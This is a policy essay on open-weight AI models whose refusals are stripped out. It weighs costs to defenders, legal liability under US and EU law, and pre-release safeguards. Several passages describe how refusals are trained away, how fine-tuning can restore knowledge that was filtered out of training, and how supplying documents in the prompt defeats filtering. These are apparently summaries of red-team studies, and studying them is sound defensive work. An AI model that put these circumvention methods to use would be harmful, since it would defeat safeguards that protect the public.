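People who maintain software face extra work even when nobody attacks. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, about nine per project, and rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If checking and fixing each one took four hours, which is only a guess, the total would be about 9,700 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects and would do much of this work unpaid.

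Some of that work might have been needed anyway, because some of the flaws were about 40 years old and someone could have found them at any time. Cheap models make the work urgent, because maintainers can no longer assume that a flaw is too obscure for an attacker to notice.

Security teams have to move faster for the same reason. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues built their attacks in under two days. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the time from test version to release. Each extra update also adds work for companies, since many test new software before giving it to staff.

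The wider public pays through taxes, which fund the government institutes that test these models, and through higher prices when businesses pass on their security costs. Most of these costs would exist even if every open-weight model kept its refusals, and some would exist even if all models were closed. Only the part corresponding to H₂ − H₁ comes from publishing versions without refusals, and nobody can reliably separate it from the rest.

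### What defenders gain

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both software makers and criminals can use that ability. Even Fasano and colleagues, who are among the model's harshest critics, accept that it can help people secure their systems. The model is also cheap, which matters to a small charity or a volunteer project. In AISI's tests, a task that cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with the older GLM-5.2.

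Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated. The outcome probably depends on how quickly people install security fixes. A fix protects people permanently once they install it, but the exploit works on them until then. A browser that updates itself every week is exposed for days. A hospital with old, hard-to-update equipment may be exposed for years, and it gains little when someone else discovers the flaw.

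Lambert expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to level off eventually as people work through the existing flaws, but he thinks this will take a long time. If he is right, defenders could end up better off after a few damaging years. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance.

These gains come almost entirely from the capable original models, because they accept neutrally worded hacking tasks from defenders as well as criminals. Some malware analysts would still benefit from a version without refusals, but far fewer people outside security work have a protective use for one. Police trainers who want to simulate extremists, for example, are a small group, and a developer or government could give them such a model without publishing it.

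## Who is legally responsible when such a model is used to do harm?

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights. A hobbyist modifies the model so that it no longer refuses requests, a redistributor makes a smaller copy, and a host offers that copy for download. A fraudster uses it to write a message to a pensioner, posing as her bank. She transfers $20,000, and an attachment to the message deletes the family photographs from her computer.

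The fraudster is liable for all the harm to the pensioner, but she would find it much harder to recover money from anyone else, in the US or the EU. One reason, which has little to do with AI, is that the law on accidental harm mostly protects people's bodies and property, and her biggest loss is purely financial. No court seems to have ruled on harm done with an unrestricted open-weight model, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about guns, machines and websites.

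### Criminal liability

Under US federal law, a fraudster who sends a scam message written by a model commits wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Using the model is no defence.

Helping someone commit a crime is also a crime, but only if the helper means to help. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required advance knowledge of the crime and a choice to take part anyway. The hobbyist, the laboratory, the redistributor and the host don't know that this fraudster exists. Knowing that some downloaders are criminals probably doesn't make them accomplices.

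Evidence of purpose could change that. Someone who builds a tool for fraud, sells it to fraudsters and explains how to use it faces far more legal risk than someone who posts a general-purpose model. The developers behind the 411 GitHub applications that 10a Labs classed as explicitly malicious are therefore at greater risk than most people who modify models.

### Could the laboratory be negligent?

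To win a negligence case in the US, the pensioner must show that the laboratory owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. State law governs most of this, so the answer can vary by state.

Duty is the main obstacle to recovering the $20,000. The American Law Institute, which summarises state law for judges, recognises no general duty to avoid unintentionally causing others purely financial loss. The photographs are closer to damaged property, but it is unsettled how far American law treats data as property.

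A patient injured because ransomware shut down a hospital would have a stronger claim, but a defendant doesn't always owe a duty of care to someone physically injured through a third party's crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty of care in how they marketed their guns. Congress could create a duty for AI. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating one for developers of the most advanced models in September 2026 but had published no text.

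To decide whether a defendant breached a duty, judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Learned Hand, a federal judge, expressed this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, only that part belongs on the right-hand side.

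Weighing the cost of safeguards against the harm they would prevent helps the laboratory. If stronger safeguards cost $2 million and would have prevented only $100,000 of expected harm, because a modifier could still remove them cheaply, leaving them out would not be negligent. Tests by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI suggest that such removal is a realistic concern.

The pensioner's lawyer could reply that keeping the weights private would certainly have worked as a precaution. But the burden of that precaution, B, would include everything that legitimate users would have lost. A court would have to weigh that loss against the harm added by the release, which nobody has measured.

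### Does the modification break the chain of causation?

A pensioner who sues the laboratory after losing money to a phishing message must first show that she would have kept the money if the laboratory had not published the model. This is difficult, since the fraudster could probably have written a similar message with another model or by hand. It would be easier for the victim of an attack that required rare technical skill.

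She must also show that the hobbyist's alteration and the fraudster's crime don't relieve the laboratory of responsibility. Courts used to treat a stranger's crime as breaking the chain of causation. Many now make an exception if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the street door unlocked can be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant.

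Two New York cases about altered machines are the closest to the hobbyist's role. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was injured. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial alteration made after the sale, even though the manufacturer knew what its customer was doing. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed the guard. The same court accepted that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the danger of foreseeable alterations.

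On this reasoning, a New York court might well reject a claim that the laboratory designed its model badly. A duty to warn would do little to help the pensioner, because a warning could reach only the people who download the model. Courts in some other states are more willing to hold a manufacturer responsible for a foreseeable alteration, and a laboratory can hardly call this alteration unforeseeable when modifiers make it so routinely.

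Scholars disagree about what courts should do. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a RAND primer, concludes that developers face a significant risk of liability when third parties misuse their models, but that states may treat such cases very differently. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers of the most dangerous systems should pay for harm even if they were careful. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that liability for downstream harm falls hardest on open developers, who can't control what others do with their models.

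Those positions are partly about different harms. Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes, where the victims could never be fully compensated and prevention matters most. Weil's argument is much weaker for a phishing message that a small model can write.

### The hobbyist and the redistributor

The hobbyist can't blame an unforeseen alteration, because they altered the model on purpose. Someone who advertises that a model will answer anything will also struggle to claim that they didn't foresee misuse. But the pensioner would still face the rule on purely financial loss, and the hobbyist has a good argument against causation, because the fraudster could have downloaded one of several thousand other unrestricted models.

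The redistributor looks more innocent because it reduced the file's size without changing the model's behaviour, but the smaller copy may be the only one that would run on the fraudster's laptop. A court might also treat a redistributor that selects unrestricted models by hand differently from one that converts whatever users request, because the first knows more about what it is passing on.

### Product liability for something free

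American product liability law can make a seller pay for harm caused by a defect even if the seller was careful. It covers businesses that sell or distribute products, including those that give products away to promote something else. A laboratory that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service could be covered, while a hobbyist who gives files away probably isn't.

It is less clear whether a model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product, after two people relied on the book and became seriously ill. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed, after a teenager who had long conversations with the chatbot died by suicide. The parties later settled, so no higher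 court reviewed the decision.

That case involved a finished app that a company ran and controlled. A file of weights is less like an ordinary product. Even if it counts as one, product liability law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the pensioner recover her $20,000.

### The host and Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a hobbyist made a modified model and the host only stores it, the host has a strong defence, provided a court accepts that weights are "information". The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or material the host helped to create.

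Section 230 also protects users of online services. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a person who had reposted someone else's article. Someone who reposts a hobbyist's model could claim the same protection. A plaintiff might answer that converting the file helped create it, but the conversion adds nothing to the model's output.

A company that runs an unrestricted model for customers, as Venice does, is in a weaker legal position because its own computers generate the text. Perault argues in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023) that such a company helps create the output and so loses Section 230 protection. Miers (2023) argues on Techdirt that the company should keep the protection because the output depends on what the user types. Perault's reading seems closer to the wording of the law, which withdraws protection from anyone even partly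 responsible for creating the information.

### What a licence can disclaim

Open-weight licences usually provide the model "as is" and disclaim responsibility for damage. The disclaimer can limit claims by anyone who accepts the licence, such as a company whose adapted chatbot fails, but it doesn't bind the pensioner, because she never accepted the licence.

Some licences also forbid illegal uses. The laboratory may be able to sue the fraudster for breaking that term, but the pensioner gains no claim of her own. The term may help the laboratory show that it took some care, though a court is unlikely to give much weight to a condition that nobody enforces.

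### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, explicitly makes software a product. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

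The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Its recitals, or explanatory notes, exclude purely financial loss. The pensioner could therefore claim the cost of restoring her photographs, but not the $20,000. If she can restore them from a backup for free, she may have no material loss to claim for.

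She would also need a defendant whom the directive covers, and it doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption almost certainly covers the hobbyist and any unpaid redistributor.

The laboratory is harder to classify as commercial or non-commercial. Giving something away can still be a commercial activity, and the recitals mention products that companies supply free in a sponsorship campaign. A company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid service seems commercial in that sense. But the recitals do not treat posting free software in an open repository as marketing it unless this happens in the course of business. A court will have to decide how closely the release must be connected to the company's business.

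A laboratory could also argue that weights aren't software, though this argument seems weaker. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", and weights are a little like data because they do nothing until another program runs them. But weights determine nearly everything the resulting system does, and the recitals name AI systems as an example of software.

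### Substantial modification

If someone substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market, the directive treats that person as the manufacturer of a new product. This probably applies to the start-up that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 that doesn't refuse requests, because the start-up acts commercially and software counts as a product even if customers use it over the internet. The start-up could be liable for a version it offers in 2027 even though Z.AI published the original before the directive applied.

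Product safety law determines which modifications count as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the directive treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

Removing refusals plausibly increases the risk, but the test also requires that the original developer did not foresee the change. OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss before publishing it, so it could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen such changes. Read literally, the test would then free the modifier from a manufacturer's liability because OpenAI had anticipated the modification. A court could avoid that result by using the looser test described in the recitals, under which a change to the product's risk profile is enough.

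Whether an open licence puts modifications within the manufacturer's "control" may be the directive's most important open question for developers of open-weight models. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. If that permission counts as consent, the laboratory remains responsible for the unrestricted version. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to components that other people add to a product merely by failing to forbid them, but an explicit licence goes further than failing to forbid.

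If the licence doesn't count as consent, the laboratory can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release. The pensioner would answer that the defect was there from the start, because the model's refusals were so easy to remove. The result would depend on how much safety the public is entitled to expect from an open-weight model, and today's models set a low standard.

Some of the laboratory's other defences would fail. If a defect helped cause the damage, the fraudster's crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer also can't use a licence to exclude liability to an injured person.

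The redistributor and the host have lighter responsibilities. A commercial redistributor could count as a distributor. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible business in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. This is a real risk for a company that takes files from anonymous accounts. A host that only stores files is normally an intermediary, and the directive applies to online marketplaces only in narrower circumstances, such as when a consumer would reasonably think the platform itself was the seller.

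Victims can still sue under national fault laws as well as the directive. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law is generally much more restrictive about such claims. A French pensioner could try to recover the $20,000 from the hobbyist, but she would have to prove fault and causation without the directive's help.

### When does a modifier take over the developer's duties?

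The EU's AI Act imposes duties that regulators enforce, but breaking them doesn't automatically entitle a victim to compensation. For general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, these duties fall only on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk associated with the most advanced models). As an indicator, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

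Removing refusals doesn't come close. If the laboratory trained its eight-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb for training gives

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. At 400 trillion operations per second, the hobbyist would need about 167,000 chip-hours to reach it, or $333,000 at $2 an hour. Put another way, the hobbyist would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens. Ten chip-hours of work would be 0.006% of the threshold.

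If GLM-5.3's main training run took 4.75 million chip-hours, as estimated earlier, the threshold is about 1.58 million. Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours to remove the refusals, or 0.14% of the threshold. The true share is probably lower, because the chips were unlikely to be running at full training speed.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 23,000 chip-hours at the same speed. Anthropic's 2,200 chip-hours would still be less than a tenth of that. For a model with systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a hundred times as high.

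The Commission chose computing power because it is fairly easy to estimate and usually reflects how much new data went into a model. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed, because removing refusals takes very little of it and can make a model answer most harmful requests.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only "in exceptional circumstances", so a hobbyist faces little legal risk for now. The hobbyist also has a separate defence, since putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A regulator could still argue that a modification that uses little compute changes systemic risk significantly, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the guidelines aren't binding.

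### Who is left with duties under the AI Act?

Only the developer remains responsible. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the European Commission treats the developer, not the host, as the provider. Redistributors aren't covered either, because the definition of a distributor in the Commission's *Article 3* applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and not to general-purpose models.

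The laboratory's own duties may be light. Under the open-source exemption in the European Commission's *Article 53*, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on its model, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but neither concerns whether the model refuses harmful requests.

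To qualify for the AI Act's exemption, the laboratory must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying, though it may sell optional services. A licence that requires large companies to seek separate permission does not qualify, but one with proportionate limits on dangerous uses can. A commercial laboratory can have this exemption and still be liable as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, because the directive's exception for free software applies only outside business.

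The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. GLM-5's main training run took an estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the threshold, so later training could have pushed GLM-5.3 over it. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

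The Commission shifts duties to large-scale modifiers because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. By implication, smaller modifications remain the original provider's concern. The developer of a systemic-risk model should therefore assess what happens when someone removes its refusals, because nobody else will be required to.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, though that wouldn't recall the copies people already have.

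One new EU rule directly addresses missing safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from 2 December 2026 companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent it from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The rule covers images, video and audio, so it wouldn't affect a text model that writes fraudulent messages.

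### California's vetoed alternative

California nearly adopted a different rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Under the bill text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version would have counted as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

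The computing requirement was stricter than the often-cited $10 million figure. At the speed and price used above, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 21 million chip-hours and cost $42 million.

| | EU guideline | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a modifier | More than a third of the original's training compute | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals (about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, $4,400) | 0.14% of the threshold | 0.01% of the computing and 0.04% of the cost |
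| Would the original GLM-5.3 be covered? | Yes, as a general-purpose model | Probably not, since GLM-5's main training run used about 7% of the required computing |
| Who answers for a cheaply modified version | Nobody explicitly; the original provider keeps its own duties | The original developer |

Both rules leave the hobbyist without duties, but SB 1047 would have placed different duties on the original developer. The law firm Foley explains that a version fine-tuned with less computing would have counted as a "derivative" of the covered model. Developers could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

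That would have allocated responsibility more clearly than the EU's rules do, because a developer would have known that it had to consider unrestricted versions before release. It would also have demanded more of open developers, who can't control modified versions of their models. It would not have helped the pensioner, because her loss was far too small and the eight-billion-weight model used less than 1% of the computing required for coverage.

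### Defendants who can't be found or can't pay

Even a pensioner with a good legal claim may have nobody to collect from. The fraudster may be abroad, and the hobbyist may be known only by an anonymous account. A court can sometimes order a platform to reveal what it knows about a user, but that won't help much if all it has is an email address created for the account.

Suing a foreign laboratory is difficult even when the victim can identify it. An American court must first have jurisdiction over the laboratory, and the victim would then need to find assets in the US or persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The EU's Product Liability Directive is meant to solve this problem by also making EU importers and representatives liable for foreign manufacturers' products. But people download open-weight models directly, often without any importer, and the AI Act exempts many open-source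 developers from appointing a representative. That exemption seems to leave victims with one fewer party to sue.

When defendants are poor, victims may go uncompensated and potential defendants have less reason to prevent harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people take too little care if they can't pay for all the harm they might do. A hobbyist whose only asset is $5,000 in savings loses the same amount whether they cause $10,000 of damage or $10 million, so raising the financial penalty above $5,000 gives them no further reason to be careful.

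One argument for making the laboratory pay is that it has more money than the others involved and decides whether to publish the model. Under strict liability, it would pay for harm done with its model even if it had been careful. The victim wouldn't have to prove which safeguard a reasonable laboratory would have used, and the laboratory would have to consider whether releasing the model was worthwhile.

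The difficulty is that the laboratory would pay for the harm a release does to strangers but would not be paid for the benefits they receive. For example, a release might earn the laboratory $5 million and give other people benefits worth $50 million.

| Harm to others | Overall effect of the release | What a careful laboratory does under negligence | What it does under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
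| $10 million | Gain of $45 million | Publishes | Doesn't publish |
| $100 million | Loss of $45 million | Probably publishes | Doesn't publish |

Strict liability leads to the right decision in the second row and the wrong one in the first. The table assumes that courts applying negligence look at individual precautions and rarely at whether the laboratory should have published at all, and that victims can trace the harm to the model. If they usually can't, a laboratory under strict liability would pay for much less than the full harm its model does, and it might publish in both cases.

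The case for strict liability is strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe, because the harm would be enormous and investigators would try hard to trace its source. For small models and ordinary fraud, strict liability would probably discourage useful releases without compensating many victims.

Compulsory insurance, which Weil proposes alongside strict liability, could ensure that money is available to pay claims. It would also give insurers a reason to check a laboratory's safeguards before release. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are hardly any for open-weight models. One flaw could also produce thousands of claims at once, which is harder to insure than separate accidents. Governments could require a few large laboratories to buy insurance, but they couldn't easily require it of more than a thousand modifiers whose names they don't know.

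A compensation fund would pay victims without anyone having to identify the model or the person who altered it. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries use such schemes when nobody liable can pay, preferably funded without public money. Laboratories, hosts and companies that sell access to models could contribute according to their revenue. This would spread the cost, but it would do little to prevent further fraud because contributions wouldn't depend on how safely each company behaved.

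## What can developers do before they release weights?

A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, so nearly everything it can do about misuse has to happen before release. The options range from adding a few paragraphs to the licence, which takes almost no effort, to not publishing the weights at all, which gives up the whole benefit of an open release. The easier options mostly depend on the goodwill of whoever downloads the model.

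### Licences and use policies

Many developers attach a use policy, a list of things that users promise not to do with the model. Writing one takes a few hours of a lawyer's time. The policy can influence a company with a legal department, but it is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to commit wire fraud.

Z.AI published earlier versions of GLM under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, the licence for GLM-5.3 adds a condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any 12 months, it must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model commercially. Z.AI decides what the review involves.

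The condition also covers modified versions, so a giant cloud company would need Z.AI's approval to sell an unrestricted GLM-5.3, though few companies of that size would want to. Everyone else may alter the model freely. According to noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), the licence expressly grants the right to fine-tune it and produce derivative works. A hobbyist may therefore remove the refusals, and a start-up may sell access to the result. The clause looks better suited to controlling which large competitors profit from the model than to preventing misuse.

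If European regulators treat the clause as a demand for separate permission, Z.AI could also lose the AI Act's open-source exemption and have to prepare technical documentation.

### Access forms

A developer can also require people to apply for access to the weights. Hugging Face lets a publisher put a model's files behind a form and approve each request by hand. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on the site, uses this feature to reproduce the form organisations used to apply to become Z.AI's security partners. The main burden is the staff time needed to read applications.

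An application form can work well when the model stays on the developer's computers, but when applicants receive the weights, it works only until one of them passes on a copy. Suppose each approved applicant has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that no copy gets out is then 0.99ⁿ for n applicants, which is 37% for 100 applicants and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. In February 2023, Meta released its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and copies were circulating publicly within two weeks.

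### Staged release and the GLM-5.3 delay

In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and watches for problems while it can still change its plans. After announcing GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time for safety evaluations and security hardening.

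*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

The weights were more likely released on 28 August, the date given in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), than on 25 August, as some accounts say. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* still lists the weights as due, even though it covers the release of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August. Z.AI therefore seems to have used the full two weeks.

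Z.AI described three protections for GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two protect only Z.AI's own service. The trained refusals were included in the released weights, and Anthropic later removed most of them cheaply. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged when it announced the model that it couldn't control how people used or modified the published version.

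The delay also didn't cover Flash, another model in the same family. Z.AI published Flash's weights under the MIT licence while the full model was still under evaluation. Z.AI may have treated Flash differently because it is smaller and presumably less capable, but Flash still built a working attack on Chrome in Anthropic's tests.

The two weeks gave security partners a head start, and Z.AI opened a programme that lets open-source maintainers use a GLM model to scan their code for flaws. It isn't clear how many flaws anyone fixed in that time. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Defenders with access to closed models had already had most of that time to prepare, so two weeks is short by comparison.

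Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* gives no results from the safety checks, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks revealed a problem or led to any changes in the model. Z.AI also doesn't seem to have said what result would have made it cancel the release. Without such a condition, a delay gives other people time to prepare but does little to protect them from a model that turns out to be too dangerous.

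### Worst-case testing

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested for misuse by measuring how often the model refuses. This tests only the version they publish, and people who modify the model remove its refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker trained it further (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

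Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and gave it tools such as a web browser.

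Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared the altered model's biology scores with those of three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

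In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the DeepSeek model. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with existing open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

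OpenAI was judging its own product, but its conclusion about marginal risk is more convincing because only gpt-oss got the extra training. The comparison therefore understated what an attacker could do with the rival open-weight models.

A bigger problem is that the test measured what gpt-oss could do with the tools of mid-2025, but the weights will be available for years. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many of the model's failures at hacking were ordinary mistakes on long tasks, such as stopping too soon or wasting time on slow commands. Better software around the model could prevent some of these without changing the weights.

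Further training can also add more than a developer expects. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes all of its improvement to post-training. In two months, that training raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%, and Z.AI admits in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone testing the worst case for GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate this gain. Few outsiders could match Z.AI's training, but some governments and large companies could.

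Wallace and colleagues recognise that comparing each model only with its rivals also allows small increases in risk to add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher than the best one available, each release adds little, but the tenth model scores 30 points above the starting point. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit on how dangerous a model it will publish, whatever others have released.

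### Models that don't know

A developer may decide not to release a model because of worst-case testing, but the testing doesn't make the model safer, and the developer has to change the weights to do that.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. If the developer instead removes the relevant text before pre-training, the model never learns the material. Someone can still modify that model to answer, but its answers will be little better than guesses.

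O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of pre-training documents. A more selective version used a small language model to determine which flagged documents to keep.

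The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about biological threats, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 small updates to the weights. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training.

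That much training is still cheap. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at $2 per chip-hour, and someone who can run it once can usually afford to run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the real obstacle is finding good text to train on, since the research collection they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, including its accompanying tests. Text with real instructions for a weapon should be even harder to assemble.

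Filtering is also cheap for the developer. Checking the flagged documents took 0.83% of the computing used for training. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training also depends on the number of weights in use. GLM-5 uses 40 billion weights at a time, so a similar filter might have taken about

0.83% × 6.9 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.14%

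of its main training run. That is roughly $14,000 of the estimated $9.5 million. Mistakes could cost far more. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

### Where filtering fails

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models summaries of biology papers that contained the answers to a set of questions, and the models answered well. Someone could therefore supply the missing knowledge by pasting the right documents into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, helped at first. But no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied documents.

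This may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the documents can also read them without a model. But an expert gets more out of a technical paper than a novice does, and a model trained on the subject may explain the paper better than one that wasn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering seems to work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works much less well for general tendencies, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. It would also do nothing to prevent phishing, which takes only ordinary writing skill. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter out because much of the text that teaches people to attack software also teaches them to defend it. Casper and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems.

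Removing only part of the material may also achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut this way. The model may have learned the same facts from the remaining half.

Later research has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Dropping a whole document removes harmless text along with the harmful part, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied removing individual tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more as models got larger.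 This is encouraging because larger models might have been better at learning from the few relevant passages that a filter misses, and so have needed stricter filters.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also suppressed the unwanted subject during pre-training, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. Bringing a model with one billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. An attacker could easily get that much medical text, since millions of abstracts are free online. The increase would be a much bigger obstacle for a subject with little useful text available.

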